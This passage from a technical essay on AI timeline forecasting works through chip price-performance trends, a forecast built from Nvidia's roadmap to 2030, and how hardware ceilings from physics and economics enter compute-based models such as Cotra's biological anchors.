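| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI clusters, 2019–2025, 16-bit | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 | 0.15 |
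| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit with sparsity | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chip generations since the early 2010s | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Epoch AI, sales-weighted | All purchases, 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 0.17 |
| Refit of that series | 2023–2024 only | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Refit of that series | 2024–2025 only | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Refit of that series | Nvidia chips only | 1.8 | 0.17 |
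| Refit of that series | GB300 without its 4-bit bonus | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Prices from that series | A100 (2020) to GB200 (2024) | 3.1 | 0.10 |

A reasonable central rate is a doubling every 2.1 years, which is 0.14 OOM or 39% a year. The sales-weighted series gives this rate once the gain from 4-bit precision is removed, and it is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend over 18 years. A doubling time of 2.5 years is also defensible, and Epoch AI still uses it for the long run, but several of the estimates near 2.5 years rely on 32-bit speeds or on clusters from before Blackwell. The two rates differ by only about 0.02 OOM a year.

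The low rate is a doubling every 3 years (0.10 OOM, or 26% a year), which fits both the GPUs with the best price-performance up to 2021 and the improvement from the A100 to the GB200. The high rate is Epoch AI's figure of a doubling every 1.7 years (0.18 OOM, or 50% a year). Justifying a higher rate would require treating the switch to Blackwell as the normal pace or assuming that number formats will keep getting shorter.

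In the earlier example of a 5-OOM gap, the wait is 4.5, 4.4 or 4.3 years at the low, central and high rates if spending and algorithmic progress continue at their recent pace. Once spending reaches its limit, the wait is 21, 18 or 16 years. For a distant milestone, the central rate is a better default than the 1.7-year figure, which is based on three years of data and a single large step.

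## Turning a chip roadmap into a price-performance forecast

A trend fitted to past chips ignores what chip makers have already announced about their next ones. Nvidia publishes its plans a few years ahead. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), the plan ran to 2027 when Nvidia showed it in June 2024 and to 2028 a year later, and in March 2026 Nvidia added details but no further year. Buyers take a while to switch to a new chip, so a roadmap to 2028 is enough for a rough forecast to about 2030. The procedure has five steps:

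1. List the announced chips with their dates, and record the speed of each in one number format.
2. Estimate a price for each chip, because roadmaps leave prices out.
3. For each year, estimate what share of spending goes to each generation, and average speed per dollar using those shares as weights.
4. Put the prices in constant dollars and convert speed per dollar into FLOP per dollar.
5. From the year the roadmap runs out, continue at a long-run rate.

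### Speeds in one number format

Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell is Rubin. At its March 2026 developer conference, Nvidia also showed Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, and Feynman, which uses stacked chips and is planned for 2028, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*.

Nvidia lists Rubin's speed separately for each number format. The table compares those speeds with the earlier chips' speeds, in PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations a second) and without sparsity.

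| Arithmetic | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit | – | 10 | 15 | 35 | 2.3 |

Rubin is between 1.6 and 3.5 times as fast as the chip it replaces, depending on the number format. The choice of format mattered much less for older chips. Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with the usual two times, so Nvidia seems to have devoted most of the new circuitry to low-precision formats.

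I'd normally expect a forecaster to pick the format that developers use for training, but labs don't publish this consistently.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit speed without sparsity, on the understanding that major labs now both train and run models in 8 bits. Nvidia's training projection also supports this choice. The company expects Rubin to train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need, which is much closer to the 3.5-fold gain in 8 bits than to the 1.6-fold gain in 16. That is a vendor's projection for one type of model, and faster memory and links between chips probably account for some of the reduction. However, Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely in past cycles, so a developer who still does much of the work in 16 bits will gain less from Rubin at first. The path below uses 8-bit speed for every chip.

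The easiest mistake to make in this step is comparing speeds in different number formats. Rubin's headline figure of 50 PFLOP/s, which is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, is 50 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but Rubin is only 4 times as fast as the H100 in 16 bits and 9 times as fast in 8 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", the popular claim about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, for the same mistake. It switches from 16-bit to 4-bit speeds over time, and the resulting rate is nearly double the one they find.

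Epoch AI's sales-weighted index has a subtler version of the problem because the GB300's score includes a bonus for 4-bit performance. The GB300 scores 2.33, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, but it would score about 1.5 in 8 bits. A forecaster who starts from 2.33 and then adds Rubin in 8 bits will underestimate the improvement from the GB300 to Rubin.

### Prices, and why a rack is not a dollar

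Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Blackwell's GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 (midpoint about $37,000) and its GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000 (midpoint about $43,000).

In June 2026, the investment firm Bernstein estimated about $55,000 per Rubin GPU, as 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* This excludes the high-bandwidth memory attached to each chip, which the Blackwell prices include. Bernstein lists the memory separately, at $1.09 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, and its rack total of $9.1 million only adds up if the memory is added to the GPU price. Including the memory, at about $15,000 per GPU, brings the total to $70,000, or roughly $67,000 in late-2025 dollars.

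| Chip | Price, 2025 dollars | 8-bit speed per dollar, H100 = 1 | 16-bit speed per dollar, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 26,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 37,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GB300 | 43,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 67,000 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

A dollar buys 2.3 times as much 8-bit compute from Rubin as from the GB300. It buys about the same amount of 16-bit compute from the two, and slightly less from Rubin than from the GB200.

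Memory is the least certain part of the price. Bernstein expects the type Rubin uses to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's largest customers have already heard that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory. A 15% rise lowers price-performance by 0.06 OOM. It would also apply to Blackwell servers if Nvidia is still selling them, so the price-performance of an existing chip can fall as well as rise.

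Performance per rack is a misleading measure of chip progress because newer racks can also hold more silicon, though Nvidia's announcements increasingly describe whole racks. In 2025 Nvidia said that a Rubin Ultra rack would offer 14 times the performance of a GB300 rack, as Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reported. The GB300 rack has 72 packages with two dies each (a die is a single piece of silicon), and the announced Rubin Ultra rack had 144 packages with four dies each. That is four times as many dies, each about 3.5 times as fast. GPU counts are also unreliable, since Nvidia has counted both dies and packages as GPUs. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) points out that the system with 144 Rubin Ultra packages was originally called NVL576, after its 576 dies.

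Analysts estimate that the bigger rack will cost about $21 million, compared with roughly $4 million for a GB300 rack and $6–9 million for a Rubin rack (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*). Dividing the 14-fold gain by the 5.25-fold price increase leaves a 2.7-fold gain per dollar. The same calculation for Rubin gives a gain between 1.5-fold, if the rack costs $9.1 million, and 2.3-fold, if it costs $6 million. The 2.3 calculated from chip prices is therefore at the optimistic end once the rest of the rack is included.

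Nvidia's claim that Rubin cuts the cost per token to a tenth is even less suitable, because it describes running a finished model, where memory and connections between chips matter a great deal. Capacity for running models can grow at a very different rate from computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

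### What has happened to Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's roadmap reportedly changed twice in the summer of 2026. Nvidia dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra for a two-die design because of manufacturing concerns, according to *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026). A week later, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed an estimate from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that problems with a circuit board had delayed the rack meant to hold the chip. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

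The number of dies per package affects price-performance less than it affects speed. A package with four Rubin-class dies does twice the work of one with two, but there is little reason to expect it to cost much less than two of the two-die packages. If the two-die Rubin Ultra runs at Rubin's speed and 144 packages still cost an estimated $21 million, its performance per dollar falls from 2.7 to 1.3 times that of a GB300 rack. Rubin's range of 1.5 to 2.3 is between these figures, so the path gives Rubin Ultra the same price-performance as Rubin.

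### When buyers actually get the new chip

The third step needs purchase shares, and Blackwell is a good test of how quickly they change. Epoch AI's quarterly table lets us compare the best Nvidia chip on sale with what buyers got for the average dollar. Both gains below are relative to the third quarter of 2024, the last before Blackwell shipped in volume.

| Quarter | Newest chip | Its gain over the H100 | Gain in the average purchase | Blackwell's share of spending |
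|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q4 | GB200 | 1.91 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | GB200 | 1.92 | 1.55 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | GB300 | 2.56 | 1.90 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | GB300 | 2.58 | 2.19 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | GB300 | 2.59 | 2.25 | 79% |

The average purchase didn't match the GB200's gain until the second quarter of 2025, and Google's and Amazon's cheap in-house chips helped raise that average. If we count only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, and rate the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, the average didn't match the gain until the end of 2025. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so by this Nvidia-only count the lag from announcement to typical purchase was about 21 months.

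The procedure can be tested on Blackwell with information available at the time. In March 2024, Jensen Huang said that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The midpoint of that range and the chip's 8-bit speed give a score of 1.8 on the scale where the H100 is 1. The GB200 actually scored 1.72 to 1.76. A forecaster could have based Blackwell's share of purchases on the H100, which went on sale in late 2022 and took 73% of spending in 2023. If Blackwell took 73% of spending in 2025 and the remaining purchases kept the early 2024 average score, the average 2025 purchase would score 1.6. The actual score, again using the GB300's 8-bit speed, was 1.8.

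The 13% error is a good result, though partly a lucky one. Blackwell took 66% of spending, and its average score was only 1.6 because the GB300 cost more without being any faster in 8 bits. The other third of spending scored 2.2 instead of the 0.94 the forecast assumed, mostly because of in-house chips that Epoch AI prices close to cost. A roadmap for Nvidia alone misses that kind of change. Skipping the third step would have caused a much larger error. Using Blackwell's score as the value for 2024, the year it was announced, would have given a figure about 65% too high, since Blackwell accounted for only 6% of that year's spending.

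Rubin seems to be on a similar schedule to Blackwell, two years later. Nvidia (2026) announced in March that the platform was in full production, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, and it has only recently started shipping the chips. Blackwell's shares of spending, 6% in the launch year and 66% in the next, are therefore a reasonable template for Rubin.

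### The path to 2030

The forecast also needs a speed and a price for Feynman, but Nvidia has published neither. For the speed, the path uses a guess that Feynman will be 2.5 times as fast as Rubin at 8-bit precision, the same gain as from the H100 to Blackwell.

The price then decides whether the extra speed makes computation any cheaper. If price rises in step with speed, a chip 2.5 times as fast costs 2.5 times as much and price-performance stays where it was. Prices have usually risen more slowly than that:

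price ratio = (speed ratio)ᵏ

If a chip's price scales as its speed to the power k, the price rises as fast as speed when k = 1 and stays flat when k = 0. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices doubled about every 5 years while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, so k is roughly 0.3. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 8.9-fold and the real price 2.6-fold, so k is 0.43. The slower-price case uses k = 0.4, which makes Feynman 1.44 times as expensive as Rubin with 1.73 times the performance per dollar, for a score of 5.9.

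Prices have sometimes kept pace with speed. For a developer working in 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB300 and costs about 1.6 times as much, so it delivers roughly the same speed per dollar.

An H100 at $26,000 provides 7.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 8-bit precision. Over a four-year life at a third of peak speed, as in the earlier worked example, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Multiplying this by a chip's score converts the score into FLOP per dollar, so a score of 3.4 corresponds to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

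| Year | Spending on Blackwell or older / Rubin / Feynman | Price in step with speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/$ | Price rising more slowly, 10¹⁸ FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100% / 0 / 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2026 | 94% / 6% / 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2027 | 34% / 66% / 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2028 | 10% / 84% / 6% | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 2029 | 0 / 34% / 66% | 10.9 | 16.1 |
| 2030 | 0 / 10% / 90% | 10.9 | 18.1 |

Both columns use the analysts' price for Rubin, so they differ only once Feynman arrives. The shares for 2028 and 2030 are extrapolated from the Blackwell pattern by judgement. All figures are for Nvidia chips. Blackwell is assigned the GB300's score of 1.5, which was also the average score for Nvidia purchases in 2025.

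Price-performance grows by an average of 18% a year from 2025 to 2030 if Feynman's price rises as fast as its speed, and by 30% if its price rises more slowly. Both rates are below the central historical rate of 39%. Growth is also uneven, at only 8% in 2026 and then 71% in 2027 as buyers move to Rubin. A forecast for a milestone in 2026 or 2027 depends much more on when buyers move to Rubin than on Feynman's price or speed.

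The guess about Feynman's speed matters more for the later years. If Feynman is only 1.6 times as fast as Rubin, its score in the slower-price case is 4.5, and if it is 3.5 times as fast, the score is 7.2. A one-year delay would move the last two rows down by a year.

### After the last announced chip

From 2030 the forecast needs a rate that doesn't depend on any particular chip, and the central historical rate of 0.14 OOM a year is the natural choice:

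FLOP/$ in year t = FLOP/$ in 2030 × 10^(0.14 × (t − 2030))

The forecast should start from the price-performance the average buyer gets in 2030. Starting from Feynman's own price-performance in 2028, its launch year, makes the initial value 0.24 orders of magnitude too high in the slower-price case, equivalent to about 1.7 years of progress at the long-run rate.

Extrapolating from the most recent jump can make a forecast too optimistic. From the GB300 to Rubin, 8-bit price-performance rises 2.3-fold in about two years, or 0.18 OOM a year. Over twenty years that gives 3.6 OOMs, which may not look outrageous next to 2.9 at the historical rate. But using Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in speed without its price gives 5.4 OOMs, and using the 14-fold gain for the Rubin Ultra rack gives more than 11, an improvement of about 300 billion-fold.

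Even the modest version is hard to justify, because much of Rubin's gain came from the shift towards shorter number formats, which can't go much further. A larger package with more dies also costs more to make.

### Better chips and more chips in AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the forecast behind the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a roadmap differently. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean splits this growth into 1.35-fold a year from more efficient chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them, and assumes that the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limits production.

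A price-performance forecast should include only the 1.35x annual growth. If factories make more chips at the same price, developers have to pay for them, and the model already includes that cost under spending. Using 2.25x would count the extra chips twice and raise the hardware rate from 0.13 to 0.35 OOM a year.

Dean measures efficiency as performance per unit of chip area, which differs somewhat from performance per dollar. Dean forecast that Rubin would reach 6 PFLOP/s in 16 bits, six times the H100's performance, on 2.4 times the area. That implies a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years, or 1.35-fold a year. Rubin actually reached 4 PFLOP/s in 16 bits. If its area grew as much as Dean expected, efficiency improved 1.19-fold a year in 16 bits, well below the forecast, and 1.55-fold a year in 8 bits, well above it. Dean was writing a year before the final specifications and had little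 reason to worry about this difference between formats.

The cost figures have held up better. Dean expected the total cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power to halve between 2023 and 2025, from $50,000 to $25,000. Over those two years, the price-performance of the average purchase in Epoch AI's table rose 2.05-fold with the GB300 rated at 8 bits, and 2.35-fold with its 4-bit bonus. The two measures differ, since Dean's includes running costs and the rest of the data centre, but the agreement is encouraging. Dean expected the cost to fall to $15,000 by 2027, a further 1.7-fold improvement, and the roadmap path above gives 1.8-fold.

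Production also looks close to the forecast. Dean forecast that new computing capacity would grow about 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year from 2024 to 2027, and Epoch AI measures 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, but put overall progress on AI 2027's quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Dean also expected limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip numbers to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, which would make price-performance a larger part of the remaining growth.

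## Setting a ceiling on hardware progress

Chips cannot keep improving exponentially forever. At 0.14 OOM a year, a dollar would buy ten million times as much computation in fifty years as it does today. Long before then, the size of atoms, the heat chips give off or the cost of chip factories may limit progress. Most compute-based models therefore include a hardware ceiling. They differ in what the ceiling applies to and in how early chip progress starts to slow, and the timing of the slowdown can matter as much as the ceiling's height.

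### How the models write the limit

Bio Anchors limits price-performance itself. Cotra's spreadsheet starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$ in 2025, doubles that figure every 2.5 years and sets a maximum of 10²⁴. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the curve as logistic, which means that it grows exponentially and then flattens:

P(t) = M / (1 + (M/P₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

P₀ is the starting price-performance, M the maximum, D the doubling time and t the number of years since 2025. The slowdown comes late, with chips at a tenth of the ceiling still improving at 90% of the original rate and chips at half the ceiling improving at 50% of it.

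This ceiling is 6.4 OOMs above the 2025 level. Heim and Epoch AI both round this to six, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* measures the six OOMs from 2020. But the spreadsheet's doubling time implies 10¹⁷ FLOP/$ in 2020, so its ceiling is seven OOMs above the 2020 level. A modeller who adds six OOMs to the 2020 level gets a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP/$, which chips reach about eight years earlier than the spreadsheet's.

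Cotra could itemise only part of the six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement. Heim lists a threefold gain from better transistors, a sixfold gain from designing chips for deep learning, and an eightfold gain from lower costs once designs change less often. Together these give about a 144-fold gain over twenty years, or 2.2 OOMs. The full six OOMs are about half of what chips gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. Heim reports that Cotra considered the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of the model.

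The Direct Approach model from Epoch AI caps the speed of chips rather than their price. It starts from a projection in which the speed of top GPUs levels off, then allows a further gain of up to 250-fold from specialised designs. (The formula in its appendix takes the larger of two numbers where a cap needs the smaller, so the text is the better guide for rebuilding the model.) It also assumes that buyers keep chips longer when new ones improve slowly, for three years if speeds grow 30% a year and twelve if they stop growing. At the model's fixed price of $5,000 per GPU, these assumptions imply a ceiling of about 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² FLOP/$, roughly two to three OOMs below Cotra's.

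In the FTM, the limit acts on research. Price-performance grows in proportion to cumulative research spending, and the returns shrink towards zero as chips approach the limit. The simplest rule of this kind makes the returns proportional to the number of OOMs left:

growth of P = r × growth of cumulative research

r = r₀ × log(M/P) / log(M/P₀)

Here r₀ is today's return, about five. Under this rule, chip progress slows from the first year. If research grows fast enough to give an initial doubling time of 2.5 years and the ceiling is 10²⁴, chips gain 2.0 OOMs in twenty years, while the logistic curve with the same ceiling gains the full 2.4. The FTM can offset some of this slowdown because research spending rises and AI takes over part of the work.

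In the AI Futures model, users have to build any ceiling into the yearly compute amounts.

### When a ceiling moves the date

A ceiling delays a milestone only if hardware progress slows before the milestone's compute requirement is met. Running the model without a ceiling gives the number of years until the milestone, T. If price-performance grows by h OOMs a year, it will have improved by h × T OOMs by then. The ceiling hardly matters if h × T is more than one OOM below x, the number of OOMs between today's price-performance and the ceiling.

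For the logistic curve, the shortfall in price-performance is very nearly

shortfall = log₁₀(1 + 10^(h × T − x))

The shortfall is 0.04 OOM when the trend is one OOM below the ceiling, 0.3 OOM when the trend reaches the ceiling, and roughly h × T − x once the trend is well past it. As with any one-off loss, dividing the shortfall by the total growth rate gives the delay. But here T must include the delay, because the shortfall keeps growing.

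Cotra's ceiling is far away by this test. The trend would take 53 years to cover the 6.4 OOMs to the ceiling at a 2.5-year doubling time, and 36 years at a 1.7-year doubling time. For each OOM the ceiling is lowered, the trend reaches it 8.3 years sooner at the slower rate and 5.6 years sooner at the faster one.

| Ceiling, FLOP/$ | OOMs above 2025 level | Trend reaches it, 2.5-year doubling | Trend reaches it, 1.7-year doubling |
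|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 6.4 | 2078 | 2061 |
| 10²² | 4.4 | 2062 | 2050 |
| 10²¹ | 3.4 | 2053 | 2044 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.4 | 2045 | 2039 |

The next table shows the delay for milestones that would otherwise arrive in a given year. It uses the logistic curve, a 2.5-year doubling time and the growth rates that apply after the spending limit.

| Ceiling, FLOP/$ | Due in 2035 | Due in 2045 | Due in 2055 | Due in 2065 |
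|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | none | none | none | 2 weeks |
| 10²² | none | 1 week | 3 months | 3.6 years |
| 10²¹ | 4 days | 2 months | 2.5 years | 10.7 years |
| 10²⁰ | 6 weeks | 1.7 years | 9.2 years | 18.2 years |

Lowering Cotra's ceiling by two OOMs causes no noticeable delay until the 2050s. Lowering it by three causes delays from around 2050, and lowering it by four causes them from the early 2040s. The delays then grow quickly because, without better chips, total growth falls to 0.13 OOM a year, so each missing OOM takes seven and a half years to make up. If spending were still growing at recent rates, the delays would be much shorter.

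A low ceiling also makes the growth rate of chips less important for distant milestones. With a ceiling of 10²⁰, chips that double every 1.7 years and chips that double every 2.5 years reach the same level by the 2050s, so the choice between them stops affecting the dates of later milestones.

How hardware progress approaches its ceiling can matter more than raising or lowering that ceiling by an OOM or two. Under the rule of shrinking returns, even the 10²⁴ ceiling delays a milestone due in 2045 by 1.9 years, if research grows steadily and the other rates match those in the table. On the logistic curve, a similar delay requires a ceiling 10,000 times lower.

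A ceiling has to follow the same conventions as the starting level. The roadmap path puts the average Nvidia purchase in 2025 at 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/$, twelve times the spreadsheet's figure, partly because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and a four-year chip life. From that starting level, Cotra's ceiling is only 5.3 OOMs away, and the 2.5-year trend reaches it in 2069.

### What physics allows

Chips have improved largely because their transistors have shrunk, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the gains in speed. It assumes that shrinking will most likely stop between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each one, until that also reaches a limit. The model's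 median dates are 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, and it predicts a final speed between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The study mistakenly converts this into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP/$. That is about how many operations a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in three years, before dividing by its price. At $5,000 a chip, the correct range is 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/$, almost four OOMs lower.

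Even the corrected figure is a poor ceiling for AI, because it covers ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores. Tensor cores have averaged about 13 times the 32-bit speed when doing 8-bit arithmetic, which would put the limit at 1.3 to 13 PFLOP/s. Nvidia lists Rubin at 17.5 PFLOP/s. Each Rubin package has two dies, so the speed per die is still within that range, but chip makers have found ways to add speed that the study did not model.

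Under the summary post *Predicting GPU performance*, one commenter objected that "process size" is a marketing label and that transistor density would be a better measure. Another asked about FLOP/$, and the reply was that Epoch AI had wanted to forecast it but found prices too hard to predict. The reply to a question about Bio Anchors was that chip progress would probably slow a bit over the next decade but not stop. The model leaves out stacking transistors in layers, which is one way progress could continue. In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), Veedrac estimated that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacking works.

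Energy gives a firmer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how much computation conventional chips could ever do per joule. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit that nearly all of today's processors use.) They add up two costs for each operation:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

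The first term covers the transistors and the second covers moving data along the wires between them. Each input has a wide range; the number of switches per operation, for instance, runs from 30 to 3,000. Random draws from these ranges give an average of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, uncertain by about 0.7 OOM either way. Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation rises with the square of the bit length, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16-bit precision. The H100 reaches about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so they estimate a 50% chance that efficiency gains will end before a 200-fold improvement.

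To use this limit in a timeline model, we have to convert computation per joule into computation per dollar. Watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, so the two have risen together. At 8-bit precision, the same assumptions allow about a 400-fold gain over the H100. If watts per dollar stay flat, price-performance stops at about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/$, which is 2.4 OOMs above the 2025 level on the roadmap path. This ceiling is as close to the 2025 level as the lowest one in the tables.

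Chips could still get cheaper after they stop getting more efficient. Makers could spread design costs over longer production runs, and buyers could keep chips for longer. Electricity would then become the main cost, and its price sets a limit even if the chips are free:

maximum FLOP/$ = FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁶ / price per kilowatt-hour

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per dollar. At Cotra's maximum of 10²⁴, each dollar of computation would use about 240 kilowatt-hours, or $24 of electricity. Cotra's ceiling therefore requires much cheaper power, much shorter number formats or a successor to today's chips. With conventional chips, a ceiling of around 10²² is easier to defend.

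A successor to conventional chips could in principle be far more efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation needs about ten erasures. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs above today's best, and conventional chips can provide about two of those OOMs. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) studies that approach on the grounds that conventional logic is "fast approaching practical limits". No commercial reversible chip for training AI exists, so a forecast that relies on one should allow time for building it.

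### Whether economic limits come first

With a logistic curve, a very high ceiling makes no difference for decades. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP/$, for example, is 7.4 OOMs above the spreadsheet's 2025 level, and reaching it would take 61 years at a 2.5-year doubling time. Limits of 10²¹ or 10²² are three to four OOMs lower, so they take effect much earlier. In the FTM, AI-driven research would also bring chips to such a limit sooner.

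Physical limits matter least for short forecasts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and they see no fundamental blocker in the current paradigm that would keep AI at human level. At the rates used here, chips improve by only 0.6 to 0.9 OOM from 2025 to 2030, so even the energy limit of 2.4 OOMs wouldn't affect a forecast to 2030.

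Rising factory costs could stop hardware progress before physical limits do. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, and that at this rate one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Investors would stop well before that. If they refused to spend more than 1% of world output on one factory and the economy grew 3% a year, they would reach that limit in the late 2040s. A commenter from the industry added that the machines that print the smallest circuits cost 2.5 times as much as the previous type. Only about 300 of these machines are sold a year, and nobody knows how to build a smaller one.

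For now, the AI boom helps sustain hardware progress, because chipmakers can spend more on a factory if it sells more chips. That help will fade once AI spending grows only as fast as the economy, which is also when forecasts depend most on cheaper chips. I think this is the best reason to test a ceiling of about 10²¹, though there is little evidence for any particular number.

Electricity is less likely to set an early limit. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* argues that electricity costs will hold AI back, but it acknowledges that power could get cheaper and that chips could use fewer transistor switches per operation but run more slowly. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 continuously for four years costs about $2,500, a tenth of what the chip costs. If its energy efficiency never improved, the chip could get about ten times cheaper before electricity cost more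 than the hardware.

Other limits on the size of a training run don't depend on price, because chips must exchange data as they train and some steps must happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data becomes a bottleneck beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that the delays stop growth at 2 × 10³¹, the "latency wall". Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the wall lower, at 3 × 10³⁰. At today's fivefold yearly growth, a developer would get from the data bottleneck to the lower wall in about three years, although processing much larger batches of data at once might raise both limits.

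Beyond such a limit, only better algorithms would bring the milestone closer, not cheaper chips. The milestone may still be reachable. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP reaches the 2 × 10³² effective FLOP that *Takeoff speeds update* assumes for full automation if algorithms have improved 67-fold since the base year, which takes less than four years at a threefold improvement per year.

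## Changing the hardware inputs of the biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 model is the easiest to test because the spreadsheet is public and several critics have rerun it with other numbers. Most changed several inputs at once, so finding how much of the change in the forecast date came from hardware takes some arithmetic.

### The model step by step

The first half of the model estimates how much computation a developer using 2020 algorithms would need to train a transformative AI system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that the finished model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For three of the six anchors, a formula turns this into training computation:

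training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network), which Cotra puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α come from how data needs have grown with network size, and K × P^α is the number of training samples a network of this size needs. H is the length of each sample, measured as the subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. Cotra calls H the biggest source of uncertainty and finds anything from one second to several years plausible, so the model has separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons.

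| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

These weights come from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 walk-through of the report. Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights for the short and long horizons. Cotra also lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs have already met, since none of those runs produced transformative AI.

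The second half of the model projects what a developer can afford.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 value |
|---|---|
| Price-performance in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/$ |
| Halving time of the compute price | 2.5 years |
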